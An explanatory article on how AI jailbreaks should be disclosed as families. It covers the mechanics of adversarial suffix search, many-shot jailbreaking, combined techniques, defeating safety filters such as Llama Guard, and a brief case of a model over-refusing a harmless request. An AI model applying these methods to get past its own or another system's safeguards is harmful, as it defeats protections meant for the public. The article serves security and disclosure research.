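# Disclosing AI jailbreaks as families of techniques instead of single prompts

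## Jailbreak families and what it means to disclose one

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give answers that its safeguards are meant to block. Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some are single prompts, but many are families, in which anyone who understands one idea can use it to write any number of working prompts, often against several companies' models. Someone who finds a jailbreak and wants companies to fix it therefore has to decide exactly what to report. That choice affects who needs to be told, what a fix has to cover and how much the finder can safely publish. AI companies have borrowed many of software security's established practices for reporting flaws, but those practices suit a single flaw in one product better than a family of jailbreaks.

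### How a chatbot's safeguards work

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict how a passage continues by training on a very large amount of text. Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. The model learns to refuse from examples and contains nothing like a list of forbidden topics, so it can fail to refuse a request that looks unlike those examples.

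Developers therefore add safety classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests or answers and block harmful ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a pair they built at Anthropic. They wrote plain-language rules for which kinds of content to allow and which to block, had a model generate training examples from those rules, and trained one classifier on requests and another on answers. As the model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), the answer classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. In a newer version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the request classifier with one that follows the request and the answer together, because some answers look harmless without the request.

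A stricter classifier threshold blocks more harmful answers, but also more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" around its model Claude Fable 5, where the classifiers block requests that are probably benign. Anthropic also uses access controls and monitors conversations afterward, so if an attack gets past one layer, another may still catch it.

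A jailbreak has to get past every one of these layers that would block it. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a prompt *P*, which the model would refuse, by submitting a modified prompt *P′* instead. The important questions for disclosure are how many such *P′* there are and what they have in common.

### From one prompt to a property of the model

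Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its detective novels whose only rule is never to reveal the culprit. The chatbot refuses when asked directly, but a reader finds that it reveals the culprit when asked for a letter written by one of the characters a week after the last chapter. The reader could report this at any of six levels.

| Unit of disclosure | In the spoiler example | What it covers |
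|---|---|---|
| One prompt (an instance) | The exact wording that exposed the culprit of one novel | That wording only |
| A template | The same wording with a gap for the title | Every novel in the catalogue |
| A technique | Asking for any document that someone in the story would write after the ending, such as a letter, a will or a newspaper report | Every template that uses the idea, including those nobody has written yet |
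| A combination of techniques | Such a document, but in verse and in another language | Prompts that work although each ingredient fails alone |
| An automatic method | A program that varies the prompts, submits them and keeps the most successful | Prompts that no person would have thought of |
| A property of the model | The chatbot learned the plots from whole novels, but learned to keep them secret only from plain questions | Every technique that exploits this gap, known or unknown |

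A technique family, or class, consists of all the prompts that work by the same idea (the third row). The best-known real template is the "Do Anything Now" text from ChatGPT's early days. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how users could add it to almost any forbidden request.

Wei and colleagues supplied early evidence for the rows further down. In 2023 they tried about thirty ways of prompting on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the two companies' own safety tests, and labeled the answers by hand. Three simple techniques were steering the opening of the answer, restricting its wording, and disguising the request. Used alone on GPT-4, they got answers to 22, 25 and 34 percent of the requests, respectively. Together they reached 56 percent, and a combination that included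 other techniques reached 94 percent. On Claude, steering the opening never worked alone, but the three techniques together succeeded on 66 percent. Both models are long out of date, but a company that tests its defenses against each technique separately still learns little about combinations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis, that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination.

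Wei and colleagues automate part of the work of writing jailbreaks, for instance by having a language model devise its own disguise for a request. *SoK*, a review of 272 studies by Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), devotes whole branches of its classification to programs that search for prompts by trial and feedback, or that use one language model to write attacks on another. A finder who reports ten prompts from such a program has reported only ten instances, and blocking them does not stop the program from generating more.

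The last row covers causes, and Wei and colleagues proposed two. With "competing objectives", developers train a model both to be helpful and to refuse, and a prompt can set one aim against the other. With "mismatched generalization", which is the spoiler chatbot's problem, the model learned from far more varied text than its safety training covered, so it can follow requests in forms it never learned to refuse.

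To test the idea, they changed the detail they thought made a technique work. Steering GPT-4's answer toward a neutral opening cut the success rate from 22 to 6 percent, and reversing the restrictions on wording cut it from 25 percent to zero. They also found an attack that often worked on GPT-4 because it could read the disguise, but failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not. They concluded that jailbreaks are "inherent to how models are currently trained."

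That conclusion would make the property of the model the most valuable thing to report, but the property is also the hardest thing to establish. Wei and colleagues could not look inside the commercial models, so their confirmation was indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treated the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for particular failures as poorly understood. An outside finder can show that a prompt works, but showing why usually takes access that only the developer has.

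The distinction between a prompt and a technique also matters for publication. Wei and colleagues told OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing, and described their strongest attacks only in concept, without the exact prompts. CNAS makes a similar distinction when it grades how far a jailbreak has spread, and counts an openly published prompt as wider spread than an openly published technique. Withholding the prompt gives only partial protection, since a skilled reader who understands the idea can write another.

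### Three meanings of "universal"

People who report jailbreaks often call them universal, but they use the word in different ways. Most often, they mean that the jailbreak works across many harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that reliably draws detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a specific domain, such as chemical weapons. They chose that bar because an amateur attempting something dangerous would need correct help at many steps. CNAS uses a finer scale, which separates jailbreaks that work on one prompt, on many prompts in one domain, and on many prompts across several domains. Narrow jailbreaks are much easier to find. In June 2026, Anthropic contested a US government order over Claude Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* asserted that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable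 to non-universal jailbreaks. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, though the testing record gives little reason to doubt it.

Others have breadth across models in mind. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, describes "universal flaws" that can affect many AI systems at once. A clearer word is transfer, meaning that an attack found on one model also works on others. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise warns that AI failures may transfer between models, and adds that several parties may then have a role in mitigating them.

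Breadth across rewordings is a separate property. A technique is a family because someone can change the prompt to some extent before it stops working, and breadth is the extent of that change.

A jailbreak can be broad in one of these ways and narrow in another. In the 2023 tests, a popular role-play template got answers to 75 percent of the harmful requests from GPT-4 and to none from Claude v1.3, so it was broad across requests but did not transfer between those two models. Wei and colleagues also noted that the principles behind attacks on GPT-3 still worked on GPT-4, even where particular prompts needed changes. A company that receives a report of a "universal" jailbreak needs to know which sense the finder intends. Breadth across requests affects how much harm is possible, transfer between models affects who else needs a warning, and breadth across rewordings affects whether blocking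 the reported text will achieve much.

### Coordinated disclosure, CVE and CWE

People who find a software flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the affected companies first and publishing after an agreed time or a fix. The security community has about thirty years of practice in this, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates such cases, describes the ideal process in *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. The finder reports the flaw to the product's maker, who checks and acknowledges the report, and the two agree on a publication date. The maker prepares a patch, which the finder may test. Both sides draft public notices, called advisories, and exchange them for comment. They release the patch and the advisories together on the agreed day. Until then, they keep the flaw from the public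 so that the maker can fix it, a period called the embargo.

A record in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list usually follows. Each CVE number identifies one flaw, typically in one product. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists the general types of weakness behind such flaws. MITRE, the American nonprofit that created both lists, describes CVE entries as specific, exploitable instances of the weakness types in CWE. Its *Process Approach* explains how MITRE links each type to the corresponding CVE entries.

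*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives the buffer overflow, where a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than the memory can hold, as an example of a CWE type. Many products have had such a bug, and each bug can have its own CVE number. CVE numbers make it easy to check software for known bugs. If a scanner recognizes version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server, a simple lookup shows that it contains CVE-2017-9788 and that its owner should update it. By that analogy, a jailbreak family looks more like a CWE type than a CVE entry, though MITRE designed neither list for prompts.

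### What a family does to these assumptions

The usual process for disclosing software flaws works best when a flaw has one cause, one owner, one patch and a test that shows the flaw is fixed, but a jailbreak family can lack all four.

Even counting flaws depends on their cause. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), two flaws should get separate numbers if a maker can fix one independently of the other. Jailbreaks are hard to separate this way. Hong and colleagues classify attack techniques separately from the model failures they exploit, and give an attack several labels if it combines several mechanisms. A family may therefore exploit several weaknesses and share them with many other families.

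Ownership is also complicated, because a family that transfers between models has as many owners as there are affected developers. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to notify each developer. CERT/CC helps with software flaws that affect several vendors, but those vendors can often trace the flaws to shared code or a shared standard, whereas rival language models may share only a training method. The nearest precedent that Spring and colleagues discuss is a CERT/CC advisory on gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Models trained this way are vulnerable to inputs crafted to make them misclassify. Spring and colleagues could not identify a vendor, because nobody owns the method.

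Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to exploit or less damaging. More safety training or a new classifier is closer to a mitigation, since a model has no faulty line of code to delete. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and says that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch.

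Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role play. The model refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, but it also refused a harmless request in the same format. For each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other technique still worked.

The hardest part of software disclosure to replace is the test that confirms a fix. In software, the finder can rerun the attack against the patched product, and customers can check a version number. Rerunning a reported jailbreak prompt shows only that the developer has blocked that prompt. A better test uses held-out variants, which are members of the family that nobody used to build or train the fix. Sharma and colleagues ran a broader test, using held-out jailbreak attempts in general instead of variants from one family. Their system refused over 95 percent of the attempts, compared with 14 percent without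 classifiers.

A jailbreak's attack success rate is the share of harmful requests in a given test that it gets a model to answer. The rate depends on the model, the sample of requests and how the answers are graded. Hong and colleagues found that the rate is sometimes low only because the model failed to carry out the disguised request, not because it had better safeguards.

A long search that finds no universal jailbreak also doesn't prove that none exists. Participants in a bounty program, which pays outsiders to find flaws, sent about 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues built. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that gets the model to answer all eight test questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would. Expert testers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial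 effort and automated tools. The final version withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. That is good evidence that one is hard to find, but the bounty participants had also found none in the intermediate version.

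## Adversarial suffixes, 2023: companies blocked the strings but not the method

On July 27, 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organization, released a program that writes jailbreaks. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) describes how the program finds suffixes, strings of mostly meaningless text that make a model answer a harmful request when a user adds them to the end of it. The researchers found the suffixes on models that anyone can download, and some also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. The program is an automatic method for producing these suffixes, which serve as templates.

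### How the search works

The search needs an open model, one whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) can be downloaded. It looks for text that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request, because a model that begins this way usually goes on to give the harmful answer. Wei and colleagues had steered the openings of answers with written instructions, while Zou and colleagues used a program to find the text that did this best. The program, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts with filler text, uses the weights to estimate which single replacements would make agreement more likely, tests a sample of them, keeps the best one and repeats.

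The program scores each candidate suffix on 25 harmful requests at once to find suffixes that work across many requests. One suffix found this way for Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, worked on 98 percent of requests that the search had not used. Another, for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, worked on 84 percent. The program can also score candidates on several models at once, which makes the resulting suffix more likely to work on other models.

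Running the search again from a different random start gives a different suffix. Zico Kolter, a co-author of the paper, told the *New York Times* that people could quickly create "as many of these attacks as you want" (Metz, 2023). Later work showed that the family was broader than the paper had described. According to *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a suffix optimized for one request on one model already tends to work on other requests and other models. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) used the same search to produce text for the beginning of a prompt, so a company that looked for nonsense only at the end would miss part of the family.

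### How well the suffixes transferred

Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* recounts that the researchers had not planned to attack commercial chatbots. After they broke Meta's open model, Zifan Wang tried the attack on ChatGPT, and to their surprise it worked. They then tested 388 harmful requests on five commercial models, all now long out of date. The table gives the percentage of requests each model answered.

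| Model | Request alone | With one suffix | With any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude Instant 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The single suffix came from a search on four open models. For the last column, the researchers tried three suffixes from the search and a fourth made by joining those three, and counted a request as answered if any of the four succeeded. The gap between the last two columns shows that different suffixes worked on different requests, so a company that blocked the best suffix would still have been exposed to the others.

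Nearly all of the automated attacks failed against Claude 2. The researchers sometimes got past its safeguards by starting with a word game that replaced key terms in the request, but they did not measure how often this worked.

Nobody knew why text optimized on one company's model worked on another's. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain the high success rates on OpenAI's models but not those on Claude Instant and PaLM 2. In his December talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) thought the most likely cause was that companies train their models on much of the same text. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) later looked inside open models and found that suffixes transfer better when they push the model's internal state further away from refusal. This finding is closer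 to a property of the model than anything the original paper on the attack could have reported in 2023.

### What the authors told the companies and the public

Metz reported on the day of publication, a Thursday, that the researchers had disclosed their methods to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "earlier in the week," so the companies had a few days at most. The paper adds Meta to the list and says the researchers shared "preliminary results." It does not mention notifying the developers of other open models, although the suffixes also worked on several of those.

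The public release was much fuller. The slides *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, by Wang, Zou and colleagues, list the paper, the code, some example prompts, and a collection of harmful requests and statements for testing models. They also link to a public notebook for attacking Llama 2. According to Metz, the authors held back other suffixes to prevent widespread misuse. The project's website showed only answers that Zou and colleagues judged relatively harmless.

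Wei and colleagues had published only the concept of their strongest attacks, whereas Zou and colleagues withheld some of their strings but released the program that generates them. Withholding those strings might have stopped people who only wanted something to copy and paste, but it could not have stopped anyone able to run the code.

The researchers published in full mainly because the method was simple, resembled earlier published work and "ultimately would be discoverable by any dedicated team." They also argued that handwritten jailbreaks were already widespread, so theirs would add little harm for now. They expected the danger to grow once people connected language models to systems that act on their own, and wanted developers to understand the problem before then. Matt Fredrikson, one of the researchers, added in the university's account that learning to mount such attacks is often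 the first step toward a strong defense.

### What the companies did

The companies' first statements to Metz were general. Anthropic said it was researching ways to block such attacks and acknowledged that there was "more work to be done." OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it was consistently working on robustness. Google said it had built important guardrails into Bard and would keep improving them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* reported that no robust defense was known and that the companies had taken "preliminary measures," which it did not describe.

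Early outside tests of the published prompts gave different results. In the blog post *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Willison tried one of the suffixes on ChatGPT through a separate software tool, and it worked as described. In TechRadar's *Researchers prove ChatGPT and other big bots can - and will - go to the dark side*, the paper's examples produced only an error message. The two may have reached ChatGPT in different ways, and Zou and colleagues warn that the developer version can behave differently from the public web page. By the time Science News published *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*, developers had updated their chatbots against the reported prompts.

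Kolter was blunter in December. He didn't think any company had blocked more than the exact string printed in the press, and he believed they had done that with a simple text-matching rule. This was an outsider's guess, but he supported it with a live demonstration. On his first attempt, he used a different suffix to get GPT-3.5 to explain how to hot-wire a car. He had warned the audience that the attack worked only about half the time and that GPT-4 was harder to break.

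At least two companies seem to have tried more than text matching, according to the same talk. Around October, the attacks stopped working on ChatGPT for a while. The chatbot would start to answer, then break off and decline. Kolter inferred that OpenAI had added a moderation system and then removed it because it interfered with ordinary use, though he could not confirm this. He also said that Anthropic had applied whatever protected Claude 2 to Claude 1, which became much more robust, though his team could still break it with some manual work. The phrase "blocked the strings but not the method" therefore describes OpenAI's response better than Anthropic's.

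A separate filter would not necessarily have solved the problem either, because the same family of attacks could work against filters as well as chatbots. When Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe, Kolter's team ran the search against it the same day. They found a suffix that made it label anything as safe. Meta replied that it had not designed Llama Guard to resist such attacks.

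### Whether a few days' notice was enough

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" said that no general fix was known, so an embargo of a few days could do little more than let companies block the strings they had seen. But waiting for a fix might have meant never publishing, since researchers had spent ten years on similar attacks against image-recognition systems without solving the problem. The embargo is better compared with a delay of several weeks or months, which might have given companies time to develop partial defenses.

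Science News reports that Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland and colleagues posted a paper on September 1, five weeks after the method's release, showing that a filter could detect the suffixes by how random the text looked. Companies with the code and two months' notice could probably have built such a filter before the public saw the method, but it would not have protected them for long. On October 23, Sicheng Zhu and colleagues, also at Maryland, posted a technique for writing readable text that had a similar effect and passed this kind of filter.

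Other dedicated teams had tried to automate attacks on safety-trained models, and the paper reports that most of those attacks had failed. This weakens the claim that any dedicated team would have found the method. GCG differed only slightly from an older method, AutoPrompt, but on Llama 2 it raised the success rate on new requests from 35 to 84 percent. Someone would probably have made the same change before long, but that is a better argument for publishing the idea than for publishing code that people could run without understanding it.

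The argument that disclosure would do little harm was stronger in 2023. Kolter conceded that the internet offers worse material than a car-theft guide that might not even work. But the argument weakens as models become more capable, as Kolter and his coauthors recognized when they warned about future systems. Someone who finds a jailbreak in a model released in 2026 could not simply rely on the same argument.

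Publishing the code also let every developer, not just the four companies notified privately, generate its own held-out variants to test a defense. On balance, releasing the method was defensible given what chatbots could do in 2023, but the few days' notice helped very little. A month or two of notice would have been a small burden on the researchers and would have given the companies time to try a filter.

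### What became of suffix attacks

The easiest defense was to filter out random-looking text. This still works against the original kind of suffix, which existing defenses easily detect, according to *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026). The paper introduces a method of searching for more readable prompts, which such filters and safety classifiers catch less often.

Science News also describes a different approach that Aounon Kumar and colleagues at Harvard took in September 2023. Their program systematically deletes parts of a prompt and checks what remains, so at some point it checks the harmful request without its suffix. The method has a mathematical guarantee for prompts that are not too long, but it is slow and covers only attacks that add text, so an attacker can avoid it by rewording the request.

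Developers can also train a model on the attacks so that it refuses them. Kolter was skeptical because an attacker with the weights can run the search again on the retrained model, and because this training had made image recognition systems noticeably worse at their ordinary tasks.

GCG has since become a standard test for new defenses, as *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) notes. But passing it may not show that a defense works against other attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks tailored to particular defenses get past them. It is also unclear whether classifiers trained on examples of jailbreaks generalize to new ones.

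Suffixes found on open models now rarely work on the leading commercial ones. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on 31 percent of requests to GPT-4.1 and on none to GPT-5. The paper's newer attack succeeded on about 19 percent of requests to GPT-5. *TAO-Attack* (2026), which improves on the 2023 search, had a success rate of 82 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two of Google's Gemini models.

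*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found a similar pattern for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Suffixes optimized on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family worked less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most 7.7 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and roughly 25 to 36 percent on other Qwen models. Attackers therefore do much better when they optimize suffixes on a model closely related to their target, and a company that releases an open model similar to its closed one may be giving them such a model.

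Low transfer also doesn't show that GPT-5 has no such weakness, because outsiders don't have its weights and so can't run the search on it directly.

When researchers have the weights, the results are mixed. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the search on three open models and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The search succeeded on 62.6 percent of harmful requests to the smallest model, 39.9 percent to a somewhat larger one and 4.0 percent to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, far larger than both. They kept the searches short to save computing power, so the last figure may understate the risk.

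They also showed that the scoring method can easily inflate success rates. An older method counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and by that measure the rate on the smallest model rose to 93.3 percent. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives an example of what such scoring can miss. Two Qwen models complied under attack but gave answers about unrelated subjects, such as Marvel characters and fitness tips.

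Better search methods have since found more suffixes that work. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly rewrote the search program, tested it and built on the results. Their target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that OpenAI built to screen messages. The agents developed their methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best of 33 existing methods got 47.5 percent of these requests past the filter, and the agents' best method got 80 percent. The attacks still required access to the filter's weights, and the researchers ran a separate search for each request.

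Other researchers have automated the writing of suffixes. *SALSA* (2026) trained a generator on suffixes collected from three families of open models. The generator produced new suffixes that also worked on models outside those families, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both old by then. The paper concludes that the suffixes share a common structure. If so, a large enough collection of blocked strings could be used to train a program to write more.

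*Claudini* repeats the 2023 case for openness, arguing that the weaknesses exist anyway and that secrecy helps only the attackers who would find them regardless. Its results complicate that argument. In a separate test on a small Qwen model, Claude Opus 4.6 started with either the full library of published attacks or the 2023 method alone. It had internet access in both cases. It reduced the error that the search tries to minimize to 0.12 with the full library, compared with 2.12 with only the 2023 method. Most of its progress came from recombining and tuning methods that other researchers had already published.

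## Many-shot jailbreaking, 2024: a laboratory warns its competitors

Outside researchers discovered the suffix attacks and gave the affected companies a few days' notice. Eight months later, Anthropic, one of those companies, found a jailbreak family in its own models and its competitors'. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), posted on April 2, explains that a user can overcome a model's refusals by filling a long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions. Anthropic had already briefed other AI developers and some academic researchers in confidence and added defenses to its own systems.

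Anthropic had proposed this kind of warning in 2023. Its *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a "responsible disclosure process" in which developers would tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. It cited coordinated disclosure in software as the model and referred to AI companies' commitments to the White House. Anthropic was piloting the process with other laboratories and acknowledged that nobody yet knew the best practices.

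Unlike most people who find software flaws, Anthropic made some of the affected products, and it warned its competitors. Warning competitors makes sense for a family of jailbreaks that transfers between models, because a developer that finds its own model vulnerable has good reason to suspect that other models are too.

### How long prompts wear down refusals

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. At the start of 2023 a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024 some models could read 1,000,000 tokens, or several long novels.

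Longer context windows made more room for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If a prompt lists some English words with their French translations, the model will usually translate the next English word without being told to. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits the same ability. The examples (or "shots") show an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the attacker's real request comes last. The model still refuses after a handful of examples, but after hundreds it often follows the pattern and complies.

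*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), the technical paper behind the announcement, mostly covers tests on Claude 2.0, a model now long out of date. Five examples had no effect. With 256, the most the researchers tried, the attack succeeded about 75 percent of the time for requests involving deception, 70 percent for discrimination, 55 percent for regulated goods such as drugs, and 40 percent for violent or hateful content, according to Live Science's *'Jailbreaking' AI services like ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus is much easier*. The longest prompts ran to about 70,000 tokens, and the researchers saw no sign of the success rate leveling off.

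The attack also worked on models from several companies. On a set of yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B give the harmful answers. Anil and colleagues left Google's models out of this comparison because Google did not let outsiders see the probabilities it required.

Anil and colleagues then varied the prompts, which gives some idea of how wide the family is. A company might try to catch the attack by looking for the usual labels that mark each speaker's turn, so they tried other formats. The attack still worked, and if anything worked better, perhaps because safety training had not covered the unfamiliar formats. In the conference version, they add that as the number of examples grows, the model comes to represent the substitute labels internally much as it does the usual ones.

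The examples don't have to match the request either, as long as they are varied. Examples about discrimination alone failed to make the model answer requests about deception, but a mixture of every topic except deception worked as well as examples about deception. Anil and colleagues suggested that a long and varied enough prompt might be a universal jailbreak.

Combining the attack with one of the techniques Wei and colleagues described in 2023 made it more successful at every prompt length, so a shorter prompt was enough. Adding adversarial suffixes gave mixed results.

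The basic attack needed the access that companies sell to software developers, because the ChatGPT and Claude websites did not let users insert an invented conversation history. It also needed hundreds of harmful answers. The researchers produced these with an internal model that had never had safety training, though they noted that a similar model was openly available.

### A law that separates a delay from a fix

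Anil and colleagues also measured how quickly additional examples help the attacker. For a prompt with *n* examples, they found that

expected −log P(harmful answer) = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is a score that is zero when the model is certain to give the harmful answer and rises as that answer becomes less likely. On the right, C sets the starting level, α sets how fast the score falls as the attacker adds examples, and K is a floor that remains however long the prompt gets. Because the score is based on probabilities, it shows the attacker's progress even while the attack almost never succeeds.

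To illustrate the effect of the developer's safety training with invented numbers, suppose K is 0, α is 0.5 and C is 8, and the training doubles C to 16.

| Examples in the prompt | Chance of the harmful answer before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% |

An attacker can reverse the fall in success rate from 14 to 2 percent by using 64 examples instead of 16. A developer who tested only prompts with 16 examples would see just the fall and might conclude that the problem was nearly solved. With K at zero, reaching a given score *s* takes (C/s)^(1/α) examples, so doubling C multiplies the number needed by 2^(1/α). This multiplier is 4 when α is 0.5 and 32 when α is 0.2. Either increase would be a real obstacle if context windows stayed the same size, but the largest had grown about 250-fold in little more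 than a year.

To stop the family at every length, a developer would have to bring α close to zero, so that extra examples no longer help the attacker, or raise K enough that the harmful answer stays unlikely.

In Anthropic's experiments, ordinary safety training made prompts with no examples less likely to succeed but left α about the same. The researchers then trained models specifically to give harmless answers to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples, and tested a model trained with one such method on prompts with up to 30. This training also changed the starting level but not α, so in Anthropic's words it "merely delayed the jailbreak."

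Testing a fix on held-out variants is stricter than rerunning a reported prompt. The developer had trained the model on many members of the family, and the held-out variants that still worked differed mainly in being longer. Anil and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker could offset some of the training's effect by adding a second jailbreak technique.

Two other findings made a lasting fix look difficult. In-context learning on harmless tasks followed the same kind of law, so training that stopped models from learning from harmful examples might also stop them from learning from useful ones. Among Claude 2.0 models of different sizes, the larger ones had a higher α, so future models might be easier to attack this way.

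### Changing the prompt instead of the model

Shortening the context window would have been the surest remedy, but Anthropic didn't want to give up the benefits of long prompts. It had more success with systems that classify and modify prompts before they reach the model.

Anil and colleagues tested two prompt-modifying defenses on deception requests preceded by 205 examples. Putting examples of refusals before the prompt reduced the attack's success rate only from 61 to 54 percent, while putting written warnings before and after it reduced the rate to 2 percent. This was by far the best result of any defense in the paper, but it comes from one category of request, and the researchers had not yet measured how the warnings affected ordinary use. Anthropic was still watching for variants that might escape detection.

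### What later work found

Meta was one of the first competitors to describe a fix publicly. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024), it cited Anthropic's research and described training its models on examples of safe behavior that follow unsafe conversations. Meta reported that this largely neutralized the attack, even when the prompt contained 256 examples, with little or no increase in unnecessary refusals.

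That success did not extend to every model or variant of the attack. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from the same generation. With 48 examples, it gave inappropriate answers to about 45 percent of one set of harmful questions. When the examples showed an assistant insulting its users, the model did the same about 97 percent of the time. Meta's published results were for a far larger model, and the company may not have trained against insults at all.

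Panickssery, who had worked on the 2024 paper, and Ackerman then trained the small model themselves. They assumed that the company running it would remove the real speaker labels from a user's text, forcing an attacker to invent substitutes, so they included many substitutes in the training data. This reduced the two failure rates to about 2 percent. It also flattened the slope, which Anthropic's training had failed to do, so that extra examples no longer helped the attacker on most of their test sets. They credited the varied labels, because without them the model did not generalize beyond its training examples. A report that describes several formats would therefore help a developer more with a fix than one that repeats a single format.

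The training had few side effects. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before and could still learn a new task from examples, which eases the worry that a fix would damage in-context learning. But in long ordinary conversations, the AI judges preferred the original model's replies.

On one of the four test sets, the slope became shallower but did not disappear. The researchers projected that the attack would start working again at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They regarded this as out of reach because they put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. If an attacker can use prompts that long, the training may only have raised the number of examples needed for the attack to work on those questions.

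Kim and colleagues also questioned whether harmful examples define the family. They replaced them with ordinary questions and answers, continuous prose or meaningless placeholder text. On Llama models, these often worked at least as well as harmful examples. The main tests also began with an instruction that encouraged misbehavior, so the filler was not the only influence. Still, a filter that looks for harmful examples would miss these prompts. As the prompts grew longer, the success rate peaked early, fell, and rose again near the maximum length, rather than rising steadily as Anthropic's law might suggest.

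Harmful examples worked better than harmless ones on Llama 3.1 8B before Meta trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but harmless examples worked better afterward. Kim and colleagues did not separate the effect of Meta's many-shot training from everything else Meta did at that stage, so they can't show that the fix caused the new weakness. Still, their result is a good reason to test neighboring variants as well as the one reported.

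OpenAI tested the attack on its early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that many-shot prompts succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on harmful requests to o1-preview and o1-mini, though OpenAI had not trained the models to resist them. When the researchers also reworded the requests in a way known to reduce refusals, the rate reached 25 percent. Some of that increase may not reflect failed safeguards, because the requests were ambiguous enough that OpenAI's rules may have allowed some of the answers. Giving the models more time to reason lowered the attack's success rate toward zero on arithmetic problems, where the right answer is clear, but had no obvious effect on the harmful requests.

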